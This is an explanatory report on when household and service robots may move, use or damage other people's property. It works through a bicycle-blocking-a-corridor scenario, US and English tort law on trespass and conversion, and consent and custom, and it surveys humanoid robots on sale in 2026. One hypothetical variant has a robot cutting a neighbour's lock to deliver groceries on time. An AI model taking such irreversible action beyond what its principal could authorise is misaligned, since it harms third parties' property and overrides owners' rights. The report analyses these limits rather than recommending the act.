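# When a robot may move or alter other people's property to complete its task

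## What is being asked, and of which robots?

Household and service robots move physical objects, and many of the objects they encounter belong to someone other than the person who gave the order. A robot clearing a dinner table will come across a guest's phone. A robot fetching a parcel may have to get past a neighbour's pram. The question of when a robot may touch, move, use or damage other people's property is partly legal, since courts have long had rules for people who interfere with each other's belongings. It is also a question of ethics and of engineering, because someone has to build the answer into the robot's behaviour.

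This report is about acts a robot performs on purpose, and clumsiness is a separate problem. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas 2026) treats crushed glassware as the hard part of domestic robotics, and for a manufacturer it may well be. But a robot that never broke anything by accident would still have to choose between moving the guest's phone and leaving the table half cleared.

### The bicycle in the corridor

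Suppose a robot in a block of flats is carrying groceries along a shared corridor to the door of the person it works for. A neighbour's locked bicycle completely blocks the way.

- (A) The robot shifts the bicycle half a metre, goes by, and puts it back where it stood.
- (B) The robot carries the bicycle down to the basement, so that the corridor stays clear.
- (C) The robot cuts the lock and moves the bicycle, to deliver the groceries on time.
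- (D) The robot cuts the lock and moves the bicycle, to reach a person who has collapsed further along the corridor.

In A and B, the lock only joins the wheel to the frame, so the bicycle can be moved in one piece. In C and D, the lock holds the bicycle to a rail on the wall.

The variants separate factors that usually occur together. Neither A nor B breaks anything, but in B the neighbour comes out in the morning and finds the bicycle gone. A rule based only on damage would treat the two alike. C and D involve the same physical act, including the cut steel, and differ only in the reason for it, so a rule based only on what happens to the object would not distinguish them.

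The example deliberately leaves open whether the building's rules allow bicycles in the corridor and whether the neighbour is at home and would answer a knock. Either could change the answer.

### Who has a say over the bicycle

The robot is an embodied agent, an AI system that acts on physical objects through a robot body. Its principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out, here the resident waiting for the groceries. A third party is anyone else the robot's act affects. This includes the neighbour, the person on the floor in D, and anyone else who needs to get down the corridor.

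The bicycle is a chattel, the common-law term for a movable thing that someone can own, as opposed to land and buildings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives furniture, clothes, plates, books and mobile phones as examples, which are the kinds of things a household robot handles every day.

Owning a thing differs from possessing it. Possession is physical control, and a person can possess a thing without owning it, as with a borrowed library book, an example Chambers gives in *Ownership and Possession*. If the neighbour has borrowed the bicycle from her sister, the sister owns it and the neighbour possesses it. According to Chambers, common law courts settling a dispute over a thing care little about who owns it in the abstract and instead decide which claimant has the better right to possess it. The neighbour's claim against a passing robot does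 not depend on proof of who paid for the bicycle.

That helps a robot, which cannot tell who owns a bicycle by looking at it but can see whether it is locked. A lock is decent evidence that somebody controls the bicycle and intends to keep control of it, and that nobody has thrown it away. Without a lock, these things are harder to judge.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an owner by default has a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession, a power to license others to do what would otherwise be a trespass, as when a host invites someone to dinner, and a power to transfer all of these to someone else. The right to exclusive possession puts everyone else under a duty not to take the thing or interfere with it. Particular legal systems trim or extend these defaults.

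The power to license matters most for a robot under orders, because only someone who holds that power can permit the robot to move the bicycle, and the principal does not hold it. The principal therefore cannot give that permission by telling the robot to bring the groceries to the door, or even by expressly telling it to get the bicycle out of the way.

An old maxim of property law holds that nobody can give what they do not have. Katz, in *Exclusion and Exclusivity in Property Law* (2008), uses it to explain why a rogue who sells someone else's property normally passes no ownership to the buyer. The maxim concerns sales, but its reasoning extends fairly easily to permissions, so a principal cannot give a robot a permission that the principal never held.

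The order still defines the task, and it can pass on whatever freedom the principal has. If the resident could lawfully nudge the bicycle aside with a foot, there is at least a case that the resident may send a machine to do the same, though whether a machine should have every freedom a person has is a separate dispute. An order, however firm, does not give the robot more freedom than the principal has.

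### Rights, liberties and privileges

"I have a right to use this corridor" can mean several things. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld classified these meanings early in the twentieth century, and lawyers still use his scheme.

In the strict sense, a right is a claim on somebody else. In an example from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, a creditor has a right to £100 only because the debtor has a duty to pay it. By contrast, a person may walk down the street because, in general, nobody has a right to stop them, though nobody owes them a duty to make the walk possible. Hohfeld called this position a privilege, and it is now usually called a liberty. A person has a liberty to do something when they have no duty to refrain from it.

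The neighbour, then, has a right that other people leave the bicycle alone, and everyone else in the building has a matching duty. The resident has a liberty to walk down the corridor, but that liberty does not by itself put anyone under a duty to keep the way clear. Perhaps the lease creates such a duty, in which case the neighbour is in breach of it, but that alone does not show that the resident may cut a lock. A robot that reasoned from "I have been told to go through" to "I may remove obstacles" would be assuming, without support, both that others must keep the way clear and that it may move their property if they don't.

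Liberties also hold against particular people. If the landlord approves of clearing the corridor, that removes any duty owed to the landlord, but the duty owed to the neighbour remains unless the neighbour's lease gave the landlord power over things left there. A liberty doesn't guarantee success either. A neighbour who calls through the door "move it if you can" has given permission but hasn't promised to bring out the key.

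Privilege has kept a narrower meaning in the law of civil wrongs, where it is a legal permission to do what a duty would forbid in other circumstances. Variant D brings to mind the privilege of necessity, which covers emergencies. Katz gives an example of how much circumstances can matter. Virtually anyone may ring a stranger's doorbell during the day, whether to collect for a food bank or to ask about a car with its lights on, but nobody may do so at midnight without a clear emergency. Someone with a privilege to interfere with property can still have to pay for the damage.

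A robot has no legal duties or privileges of its own, so saying that it "may" move a bicycle means that the people responsible for it do no wrong when it does.

### What the neighbour's right is for

Legal theorists disagree about what the owner's right protects, and their answers affect how much a robot would need to know. The view that Katz calls the boundary approach centres on exclusion, treating ownership as first of all a general duty on others to keep off. Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith defend this view partly because it limits how much others need to learn. A stranger who sees the boundary of a thing knows enough to comply, without finding out who the owner is or what she has planned. That simplicity is appealing for a robot, which may know nothing about the owner.

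Katz argues that ownership centres on the supreme authority to set the agenda for a thing, not on the right to exclude others from it. Others must act consistently with the owner's agenda, which only sometimes means keeping off. Under the Scandinavian custom of *allemansrätt*, for example, the landowner remains in charge, but hikers may cross private countryside, pick mushrooms and even stay overnight, provided they keep away from the house and do not trample the crops. Where owners have announced no plans, the law assumes they have ordinary ones, so a harmless act can still be a wrong. In Katz's example, a very thin man creeps into her bed for an afternoon nap and leaves without creasing the sheets. He disturbs nothing she had planned, but he violates the privacy that the law assumes every householder wants.

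Two cases about crossing snowy fields test the theory. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes*, an elderly couple refused to let a company haul a mobile home across their land. The company did it anyway and had to pay punitive damages, though the field was unharmed. Katz thinks the court was probably wrong. She prefers the decision in *Dwyer v. Staunton*. Snow had nearly closed the public road, so drivers crossed a farmer's field over his protests and drove through his barbed-wire fence on the way back. The court held that they were within their rights as long as they did no unnecessary damage.

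*Dwyer* is weaker support than Katz needs. She also cites it for an old rule that travellers may use private land when the public way is impassable, so the drivers may have won because of the snow, whatever the farmer's plans for his field. Both cases also concern land, and the rules for movable property differ. Her account does show that a subtler rule requires a robot to infer more. A robot told to keep off other people's property has to recognise that a bicycle is someone's, while one told to respect the owner's agenda has to guess that she rides to work at seven.

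### Robots on the market in late 2026

Few of the humanoid robots being sold go to households. Counterpoint Research put shipments above 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and above 38,000 for the year so far, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, with most of the growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues. Shipment figures overstate how many robots are working. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot, that only the low thousands of the about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were working. Buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment.

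Most wheeled delivery robots carry goods in a closed box and have no arms. If a bicycle blocks their path, they can only wait, go round it or push it.

NEO, a humanoid from 1X, is the home robot with the fullest published specification. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it at $20,000, or $499 a month, and listed opening doors for guests, fetching items, folding laundry and tidying among its uses. 1X began full production at a factory in Hayward, California, in 2026. Heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of that year as the target for the first deliveries to private customers.

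According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and runs for four hours on a charge. It can lift 154 pounds (70 kg), carry 55 pounds (25 kg) and hold 18 pounds (8 kg) in each arm. An ordinary city bicycle weighs perhaps 12 to 18 kg, which is too much for one arm but comfortably within NEO's carrying limit, so on paper both A and B are possible once it has put the shopping down. A heavy electric bicycle would be at or over that limit. Cutting a lock is not among the advertised chores, though NEO's humanlike hands are at least the right shape for using bolt cutters.

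Other machines are further off or less proven in homes. Tesla has moved its target for customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027, citing problems with its hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) describes Voxel, a $20,000 machine from the startup Tuesday Labs that is meant to tidy rooms and remember where it last saw the owner's keys. US deliveries will not start before 2028. The Chinese maker Unitree lists its H2 humanoid at $29,900 and has released a video of a successor, the H2-X, lifting a car off a trapped person, which is a larger-scale version of variant D. The video does not show whether an operator was controlling the robot, and the H2-X has no price or shipping date.

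These robots' autonomy is harder to determine than their lifting capacity. 1X describes NEO as autonomous by default and says a company "Expert" can guide it remotely through chores it does not know. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), reported in October that the NEO on sale works under an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because 1X promises early owners only "basic autonomy", and most real chores may fall outside it.

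The rival company Figure has published a success rate for its humanoids, which completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Figure ran these trials itself, but they suggest that unsupervised work in unfamiliar homes has become common enough to measure and still fails often.

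It matters a good deal who is steering the robot when it moves the bicycle. If a 1X employee in a headset is steering, a person has made the decision, and the rules for people apply with little adjustment. The same is true when a principal pilots NEO from a phone, which the product allows from anywhere in the world. But owners book the Expert's sessions in advance, and a bicycle may be left in the corridor at any time. A robot that finds one between sessions has to stop, call someone, or act on its own judgement.

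## When is touching or moving someone's things a legal wrong?

When no operator is available and the robot has to decide for itself what to do about the bicycle, the relevant law is the long-established law of torts, which are civil wrongs for which the victim can sue. Common law courts divide deliberate interference with movable things into two torts. Trespass to chattels covers taking, using or meddling with a thing in someone else's possession. Conversion covers interference so serious that the wrongdoer may have to pay the thing's full value.

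Both torts require an intentional act. Whether a machine's act can count as intentional is a question about liability. For now, the simplest test is whether the act would be wrong if the principal had done it by hand, with no permission and no emergency.

### The American test

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, publishes "Restatements" that summarise the common law of the American states. They are not legislation, but courts often adopt their wording. Two sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) set out the test for trespass to chattels.

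Under Section 217, a person commits trespass to a chattel by intentionally dispossessing someone of it, or by intentionally using or "intermeddling with" a chattel that someone else possesses. The person only has to intend the contact, so picking up a phone on purpose meets the intent requirement even if they mean no harm and think the phone is theirs. If they knock the phone off the table with an elbow by accident, its owner would have to sue for negligence instead.

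Committing the trespass is not enough for liability. Under § 218, the trespasser is liable to the possessor only if at least one of four things is true:

- (a) the trespasser dispossessed the other person of the chattel;
- (b) the chattel is worse in condition, quality or value;
- (c) the possessor lost the use of it for a substantial time;
- (d) the possessor suffered bodily harm, or harm came to some person or thing in which the possessor has a legally protected interest.

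Dispossession means taking a thing out of another person's control or barring their access to it. Locking a guest's phone in a drawer is dispossession, but moving it to the far end of the table is not, because the guest still controls it.

Ground (b) usually means physical damage, but a thing can lose its value to the owner without being damaged. The Restatement's official comments give the example of a toothbrush. If a robot scrubbed around a tap with a guest's toothbrush, most people would throw the toothbrush away, even if the robot had rinsed it perfectly.

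Under the comments on ground (c), a time is substantial if it is long enough that the loss can be estimated. Two minutes without a phone would rarely qualify, but a morning without a bicycle might, because taxi fares give an estimate of the loss.

Ground (d) covers harm beyond the object itself. Suppose a robot tidies a visitor's walking stick from beside the armchair into the umbrella stand. The stick is undamaged and only a few metres away, but if the visitor gets up, reaches for it and falls, the harm to the visitor can make the move actionable.

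### Why harmless meddling usually brings no liability

The best-known modern statement of the harm requirement is the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company's employment practices to thousands of its staff over 21 months. He breached no security, took people off his list when they asked, and neither damaged nor slowed the computers, but Intel employees spent time discussing the messages and trying to block them. The company dropped its claim for damages and asked only for an order to stop him. The trial court granted the order, and a divided appeal court upheld it, reasoning that owners can sue over unauthorised use of their property without proving that it was harmed.

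The Supreme Court disagreed. The majority reasoned that lost working time was no more an injury to Intel's computers than the distress of reading an unpleasant letter is an injury to the mailbox. They relied for the general rule on § 218 and on William Prosser's treatise on torts, which uses physical examples. A person who merely touches someone else's horse or sits in their car may have committed a "technical trespass", but the owner cannot recover even nominal damages without showing harm. The exception is dispossession, for which the owner can sue without showing any further loss.

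Land gets stronger protection than movable property (chattels), which is why the couple in *Jacque* could win punitive damages even though their field was unharmed. The Restatement's reason, which the majority quoted, is that the possessor of a chattel is already sufficiently protected by the privilege to use reasonable force against even harmless interference. For example, a guest who dislikes the robot handling her phone can take it back.

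That reason is weaker for robots than for most people. It depends on the possessor being present and paying attention, and a household robot may do much of its work while everyone is asleep or out, or when the neighbour is behind her closed door and cannot pull the bicycle back. The case law on harmless handling is also thin. Prosser admitted to "a surprising dearth of authority", presumably because few people sue over harmless contact. But the rule is stable. In 2022 a California appeal court, in an opinion by Presiding Justice Manella, still listed injury among the elements of the tort, citing *Hamidi*.

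Unlike a passer-by, a robot may shift the same bicycle every afternoon. If it never harms the bicycle, the neighbour might want a court order more than money. *Hamidi* makes an order difficult to get, because the Supreme Court of California held that a claimant seeking one must still show actual or threatened injury. The opinion discusses two federal decisions that treated automated data collection from websites as a trespass, partly because of the damage it could do if other operators copied it. A lawyer could argue by analogy that thirty robots a day using the same corridor threaten a harm that one does not. The analogy is loose because those cases concerned overloaded computers, and a bicycle can be handled carefully many times without damage.

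### How English law differs

English law has no equivalent of § 218. The *Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977* groups conversion, trespass to goods, and negligence that damages goods as "wrongful interference with goods", but it leaves the courts to define trespass. The old English writ of trespass did not require damage. Textbooks still generally treat a deliberate touching as actionable even without damage, though English decisions on the point are scarce too.

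If a robot lifts a guest's phone from a table in Leeds, its principal could face a trespass claim that would fail in Los Angeles. The difference is small in practice, because a claimant who proves a trespass but no loss can expect only a token sum and may well spend more on the case than she wins.

The Act matters more once somebody has taken a thing and kept it. A court can order its return with payment for consequential losses, let the defendant choose between returning it and paying its value, or award damages alone. If the neighbour had borrowed the bicycle from her sister, both women may have a claim, and under the Act the court must prevent the wrongdoer from paying twice for the same interest. The defendant may also prove that the sister has the better right. The neighbour need not prove ownership to sue, but ownership can therefore affect how much she recovers.

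### When interference becomes conversion

Under § 222A of the Restatement, conversion is an intentional exercise of control over a chattel that interferes so seriously with another person's right to control it that the wrongdoer may justly have to pay its full value. Newman and Smith (2024), in *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement*, describe the remedy as a forced sale, in which the converter has to buy the thing. English law reaches the same result under the 1977 Act, which ends the claimant's title once the wrongdoer has paid damages for the whole of the claimant's interest.

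Six factors help a court to decide whether an interference is that serious:

- how extensive the wrongdoer's control was, and how long it lasted;
- whether the wrongdoer meant to assert a right inconsistent with the other person's;
- whether the wrongdoer acted in good faith;
- how far, and for how long, the other person lost control;
- how much harm the thing suffered;
- how much inconvenience and expense the other person suffered.

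The Restatement (Second) of Torts illustrates the factors with a diner who leaves a restaurant wearing someone else's hat by mistake. He has not converted the hat if he notices on the pavement and takes it straight back, but he has if he keeps it for three months before noticing. He has also converted it if a gust of wind blows it off his head and down an open manhole as soon as he steps outside, even though he had it for less than a minute.

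The manhole illustration should worry a robot's designer. Each taking of the hat was the same act, equally honest and gentle. The cases differed in how long the owner went without the hat and whether he got it back, and in the manhole case the taker controlled neither.

### Two old cases about moving other people's things

Two old English decisions are closer to the problem in the corridor than the hats are, because in both a person moved someone else's property without wanting to keep or use it.

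Quimbee's *Bushel v. Miller* summarises the first case, which Chief Justice Pratt tried in London in 1718. Porters at the Custom House quay stored small parcels in a hut until a ship was ready for them, and each porter had his own chest or cupboard inside. One porter put a customer's goods where another porter could not reach his chest without moving them. The second porter moved them about a yard towards the door, got to his chest, and left without putting them back. The goods disappeared. The first porter paid the customer their value and sued the second in trover, the old name for a conversion claim.

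Pratt ruled that the first porter had enough of an interest in the goods to bring the claim, because he had paid the customer, but the claim failed. The first porter was at fault for leaving the goods where they blocked the chest, and the second had a right to move them. Pratt was less certain about the second porter's failure to put them back. He thought there might be a doubt if the claim had been for trespass, but he was clear that walking away was not conversion.

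The case is a very close precedent for variant A because it involves a shared space, an obstruction, a move of about a metre and no wish to keep anything. But it was one judge's ruling at a trial, it survives in a few lines of print, and it leaves open the question that matters most for a robot. The ruling also depends on the first porter having been at fault. If the building's rules let the neighbour keep her bicycle in the corridor, that part of Pratt's reasoning does not help the robot's principal.

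In the second case, *Fouldes v Willoughby* (1841), a man boarded the ferry from Birkenhead to Liverpool with two horses. The ferryman said the man had behaved badly and refused to carry the horses. When the man refused to take them ashore, the ferryman took the bridle from him and put the horses off at the landing to make him leave too. The man stayed on board. According to Quimbee's *Fouldes v. Willoughby*, the horses went to a hotel stable, and the hotel sold them when he did not collect them. He sued the ferryman for conversion.

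The trial judge told the jury that taking the horses and putting them off the boat was a conversion. The Court of Exchequer held that he should have asked the jury what the ferryman had intended. Lord Abinger, the presiding judge, explained that removing a thing, with no intention of using it and no claim over it, might support an action for trespass but had never amounted to conversion. The court also treated scratching the panel of a carriage as a trespass but not a conversion.

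The ferryman put the horses ashore to get rid of a passenger, whereas a robot moves a bicycle to clear a passage, but neither has any use for the property or disputes who owns it. That was what mattered to the court, and it counts strongly against conversion even if the removal was wrongful. However, the horses' owner watched them go ashore and could have followed them. Someone who finds the corridor empty in the morning has no such chance, and may reasonably conclude that the bicycle was stolen.

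The porter's case is harder to reconcile with the hat in the manhole, because both men innocently moved something that was then lost. Newman and Smith offer a way to reconcile them by arguing that conversion requires unauthorised possession, together with either a deliberate denial of the owner's rights or the loss or ruin of the thing. The diner took possession of the hat without any right to it, so he was liable for its loss. The porter had a right to clear the way to his chest, and pushing parcels a yard across a floor may not amount to taking possession of them. If that is correct, carrying an obstacle away is riskier than nudging it aside, even when nothing goes wrong during the move.

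### Honest mistakes about ownership

Good faith is generally not a defense, so the diner was still liable in the second and third versions of the story. Under § 244 of the same Restatement, a person who takes or uses a thing while mistakenly believing that it is theirs, or that they have permission, is liable unless the other party caused the mistake. In *Ranson v. Kitner*, a nineteenth-century Illinois case, hunters who shot a wolf-like dog, sincerely believing it was a wolf, had to pay its owner.

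In English law, an honest mistake about ownership is also not a complete defence, as the *Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977* indirectly shows. If someone improves goods in the honest but mistaken belief that he has good title to them, the court must make an allowance for the value he added. Someone who rebuilds a wrecked bicycle that he wrongly thinks is his would therefore owe less than its full restored value. Parliament would have had no reason to provide this allowance if honesty already cleared him of liability.

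One of two innocent people has to bear the loss from such a mistake, and only the person who took the hat chose to act, so the rule is less harsh than it may seem. Newman and Smith add that nobody can take possession of a physical thing without noticing, which puts them on notice of the risk. They describe the result as strict liability, meaning liability even without carelessness, for harm that follows from intentionally taking possession.

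Robots will make many of these mistakes. A robot that clears a hallway after a party has to guess who owns each coat, and some guesses will be wrong however good its vision is. If a coat turns out to be a guest's, the robot's well-founded estimate that it belonged to the principal does not protect the principal. The principal's own confident "that one's mine" doesn't either, because the guest did nothing to cause the error.

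The harm requirement makes this much less harsh. A robot that hangs a guest's coat in the wrong wardrobe, and brings it out when the guest asks, has probably caused no harm. If it puts the same coat in a bag for the charity shop, its principal may have to pay for the coat. The mistake about ownership is the same in both cases, so a robot that is unsure whose things it is handling has good reason to make only moves it can reverse.

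### The unfinished replacement for the 1965 rules

The American Law Institute is rewriting this area of law as part of a new Restatement (Fourth) of Property. The planned contents, in The ALI Adviser's *Property*, include a chapter called "Conversion and Trespass to Personal Property", which the members have not yet approved. The Institute's status page for the project, *Restatement of the Law Fourth, Property*, lists material approved up to 2025. This includes trespass to land, nuisance, ejectment and bailments (arrangements in which one person holds another's goods), but not this chapter. The draft that members approved in May 2026 covered concurrent ownership, leasing and mortgages, according to the Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026). The Institute scheduled a meeting of the project's advisers on a further preliminary draft for 23 October 2026.

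The new Restatement has therefore not changed the test, and §§ 217, 218 and 222A remain the Institute's position. Newman and Smith, both reporters for the project but writing in a personal capacity, give some idea of where it may go. In 2024 they described a draft, which the reporters were still revising, under which a person converts a thing by intentionally exercising "such control over the item as to deny another's superior title". That wording has no list of factors and is closer to the ferryman's case than to the hats.

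The change might make little difference for a robot that moves things aside. Newman and Smith still treat most incidental and brief interference as trespass, where the remedy is to return the thing and pay for any harm. They also keep loss or ruin as a separate ground for conversion, so a robot that lost something down a manhole would still risk liability for conversion.

### Half a metre and back, or down to the basement

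In variant A the robot moves the bicycle half a metre, goes past, and puts it back. That is intermeddling under § 217, because the contact is deliberate and the bicycle is in the neighbour's possession. None of the four grounds in § 218 applies, because the neighbour keeps control of the bicycle, it is undamaged, she loses the use of it for at most a minute, and nobody gets hurt. An American court that follows the Restatement would find no liability. An English court might find a trespass and award a token sum.

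This result holds only if nothing goes wrong. If a rusty kickstand snaps as the robot lifts the bicycle, ground (b) applies even if the robot gripped the frame perfectly. The robot's principal would be liable for an accidental stumble into the bicycle only if somebody had been careless, but is liable for the kickstand regardless, because the robot decided to move the bicycle. The robot can avoid this risk by waiting or going round.

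In variant B the robot carries the bicycle to the basement and leaves it there. This is probably dispossession, since the neighbour can no longer get at the bicycle and does not know where it is. If so, she has a claim without proving any loss. If a court doubted that this was dispossession, her loss of use could support the claim instead, once she has spent the morning searching or paid for a taxi. Conversion is unlikely as long as the bicycle is safe and she gets it back promptly, because the robot claimed no right over it and the ferryman's case strongly supports trespass instead.

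Small changes in what happens after the move can reverse these results. If the robot in A doesn't put the bicycle back and the neighbour trips over it in the dark, ground (d) applies even though the robot moved it only half a metre. If the robot leaves the bicycle by the open street door and a thief rides off on it, the case is the same as the porter's, with the doubt about trespass that Pratt left unresolved.

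How serious the wrong is in B depends on what happens to the bicycle afterwards. If the robot brings it back up within ten minutes, before anyone has missed it, the wrong is at most nominal. If the bicycle stays in the basement for three months because nobody thinks to look there, the case begins to resemble that of the diner who kept the hat. If someone steals it from the basement that night, the neighbour can argue that the robot's principal should pay the bicycle's full value, as the diner would for the hat in the manhole.

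The robot grips the frame the same way in every version, so the difference in liability comes from how long the neighbour goes without her bicycle, whether she can find it, and whether it comes back in the same condition. Distance matters mainly because it affects those things. Moving the bicycle half a metre along an open corridor leaves it in plain sight, but moving it the same distance through a door that locks behind it could be as bad as taking it to the basement.

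## When may a robot assume it has permission?

The results for the bicycle apply when the neighbour has not agreed to anything. If she has agreed, A and B are lawful, and so is cutting her lock in C. The common law calls this permission a licence. The Victorian jurist Pollock adds in *The Law of Torts* that a licence does not give its holder any share in the property.

In Canada, the person who handled the goods must prove they had permission, according to UBC Wiki's *Intentional interference with goods*, although judges there sometimes describe the lack of consent as part of the wrong itself. A robot's principal would therefore want a record of why the robot thought it had permission. The reason might be the owner's words or conduct, local custom, or an instruction from someone with authority over the property.

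### What the owner has said

A robot has to interpret even a plain statement from the owner. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, use American tort law to sort the kinds of consent that a robot would have to recognise. In one of their examples, a hotel guest asks a bellhop, "Can you pick up my bag, please?" The question is literally about the bellhop's ability, but everyone understands it as a request that includes permission to lift the bag. In another, a maître d' says "May I?", the diner extends his arms, and the maître d' takes his coat. The gesture permits this even though neither of them has mentioned the coat, but it would not permit a pat-down.

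*Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a CALI casebook chapter, reproduces the rule in § 892A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts that consent covers only the particular conduct agreed to, or substantially the same conduct, within any limits of time, area or condition. If a neighbour tells the robot that it may shift her bicycle to get past, her permission does not cover carrying the bicycle to the basement.

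The owner can also withdraw permission. Pollock writes that an owner can generally revoke a bare licence at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract, and needs no particular form of words. Locking a gate withdraws permission to walk through it as effectively as a formal notice. Similarly, if a neighbour used to let the robot move her bicycle but has now chained it to the rail, she has probably withdrawn that permission.

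Some answers fall between yes and no. Sarathy and colleagues describe a diner who holds a palm over his glass and says "not yet", which only postpones the refill. Another of their diners will accept a refill only if the wine is a particular Argentinian Malbec. A robot that recorded every answer as a yes or a no would lose most of this information.

Owners can give permission long before anyone needs it. In the English case *Campbell v Redstone* (judgment published by The National Archives), the mortgage conditions let the lender remove, store or sell belongings left in a repossessed home "as your agent", seven days after giving notice. The court held that the lender was not liable for disposing of the borrower's things. But Counsel's *Campbell v Redstone Mortgages Ltd* reports that the court took account of the "exceptional and egregious circumstances", so the case does not show that such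 a clause is always enough. A similar lease clause covering bicycles in the corridor would still be better evidence of permission than a robot usually has, because it would state in advance what the robot may do and what warning it must give.

The speaker must also be capable of consenting, which a robot may misjudge even when it interprets the request correctly. A small child who asks a robot to cut the lock off her bicycle has not given valid permission, and neither has a very drunk guest who tells it to throw his coat away.

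### What conduct and silence can show

People often give permission without words. A diner who has finished pushes her plate away, lines up her knife and fork, or leans back as the waiter approaches. One more object can change whether a waiter may assume permission. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a customer has left the bar with a little drink still in his mug, and a waiter can reasonably clear it. But if the customer's bag is still on the seat, he is probably coming back to finish his drink.

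American law can treat an owner's conduct as consent even if the owner privately did not agree. The Restatement calls this apparent consent. The person relying on the conduct must actually have understood it as consent, and a reasonable person would have to understand it the same way. Silence can count as such conduct.

The standard case on silence as consent is *O'Brien v. Cunard* (1891). Mary O'Brien, a passenger sailing to Boston, waited with about 200 other women while the ship's surgeon vaccinated those who had no mark from an earlier vaccination. She told him she had been vaccinated before. He said he should vaccinate her again, and she held up her arm. When she sued, the Massachusetts court held that the surgeon could judge only by her behaviour, and that it indicated consent whatever she felt.

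The legal scholars Jody Armour and Ann Shalleck later reexamined the trial record, and CALI reprints their accounts. O'Brien was seventeen, a steward stood at the only door, and nobody could leave without the surgeon's order. She testified that the surgeon told her she "must" be vaccinated. Shalleck concluded that it was reasonable for O'Brien to say no more, and unreasonable for the surgeon to take that as free consent. The criticism is persuasive, and for the same reason designers should have a robot treat silence as poor evidence of agreement unless the person could easily have objected.

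The person must also have known what would happen to their property. A case note under *Metropolitan Water Board v Johnson and Co* (1913) summarises the English rule from *Vine v Waltham Forest* (2000), that clamping an unlawfully parked car is a trespass to goods unless the clamper shows that the driver consented. A prominent warning sign is usually enough to show consent, but the driver in *Vine* had not seen the sign, and she won. A lobby notice saying that robots may move obstructions would therefore help the robot's principal only if the neighbour had read it or could hardly have missed it.

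### What custom allows

Custom can supply permission even when the owner has given no sign of it. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), a Wisconsin case about a schoolboy's kick in a classroom, the court said it would have hesitated to call the same kick unlawful in the playground, where the usual games carry an "implied license". Pollock observes that friends and neighbours constantly give and act on unspoken licences. For example, someone who puts a visitor's wet umbrella in the stand relies on one.

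A robot can infer what is customary mostly from its role and surroundings. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a cleaner in a hospital room where a patient has shared a takeaway with visitors. The patient owns the empty food containers, but removing them is part of the cleaner's job and nobody expects the cleaner to ask first. The cleaner can't assume the same permission for the greeting cards next to them, which are there to cheer the patient up. A robot that sorted objects by material or resale value would throw both away. Asking about the cards could also be a mistake, because it would suggest that the cleaner took them for rubbish.

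Customs vary between cultures, and what a robot knows about an individual overrides them. Someone who knows that a business contact hates being touched cannot rely on the custom of shaking hands. So a robot that remembers every objection will have less customary permission than a stranger would. Custom also tends to cover only small, ordinary acts. In many buildings, if custom applies to robots at all, it would probably cover moving a bicycle half a metre but not carrying it down to the basement.

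Some uses of other people's property may need no permission. *Why Metaphysics Matters* (Ohavi 2024, *Law and Philosophy*) argues that non-owners sometimes have a liberty to use owned objects in public places. It starts from the Talmudic principle "one benefits and the other does not lose", which concerns a squatter in a courtyard that the owner had no plans to rent out. Later Jewish law accepted that the squatter owes no rent. Most commentators reason that it would be morally wrong to insist on payment when the owner has lost nothing. A minority hold that a person who sits on someone's chair without damaging it has used a chair, but not the owner's chair in any sense that concerns property law.

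Ohavi recognises that the minority view, taken literally, would undermine the idea of trespass. He keeps two of its claims, that property law governs relations between people and that an owner does not control every aspect of an object. Someone's building is also part of the street, so a tour guide who earns a living by pointing at the CN Tower owes its owner nothing. Protesters may project "Black Lives Matter" onto a Manhattan building used only as a backdrop, but projecting an attack on Donald Trump onto Trump Tower could be a legal nuisance because it targets the owner.

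Ohavi's argument would allow a delivery robot to look at a parked bicycle and use it as a landmark. His chair example might allow slightly more, such as briefly resting a shopping bag on a café's empty outdoor table. The argument gives little support for moving the bicycle, because a corridor in a block of flats is not a public street, and moving a bicycle affects what its owner can do with it, whereas Ohavi's practical examples leave the object where it is.

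### Who can pass permission on

Principals can permit a robot to use, lend or wear out their own things. They generally can't give it that permission for a guest's coat, because under § 892A consent must come from the person whose interests are at stake or from somebody empowered to consent for that person. A host who takes coats at the door has limited authority over them. The guests have handed them over for safekeeping, so the host can have the robot hang them up or carry them to a bedroom, but not lend one to another guest who is going out to smoke.

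If two housemates own a sofa together, each may use it. On Pollock's account, one wrongs the other only by an act such as shutting them out or destroying the sofa. LawTeacher's *Interference With Goods Lecture Notes* (2018) explain that the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977 also makes a co-owner liable for purporting to dispose of the whole item without the other's authority. One housemate can therefore tell the robot to move the sofa for vacuuming, but not to take it to the tip.

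Pollock also says that a licence is personal and that its holder cannot assign it to someone else. Suppose a neighbour tells the resident, "Use my bicycle whenever you like." The resident could argue that this permission covers a robot wheeling the bicycle to the shops, because the robot is only a tool. The neighbour could reply that she trusted a friend with her bicycle and never agreed to trust the friend's robot. Her reply seems stronger where the robot's handling adds a risk she had no reason to expect.

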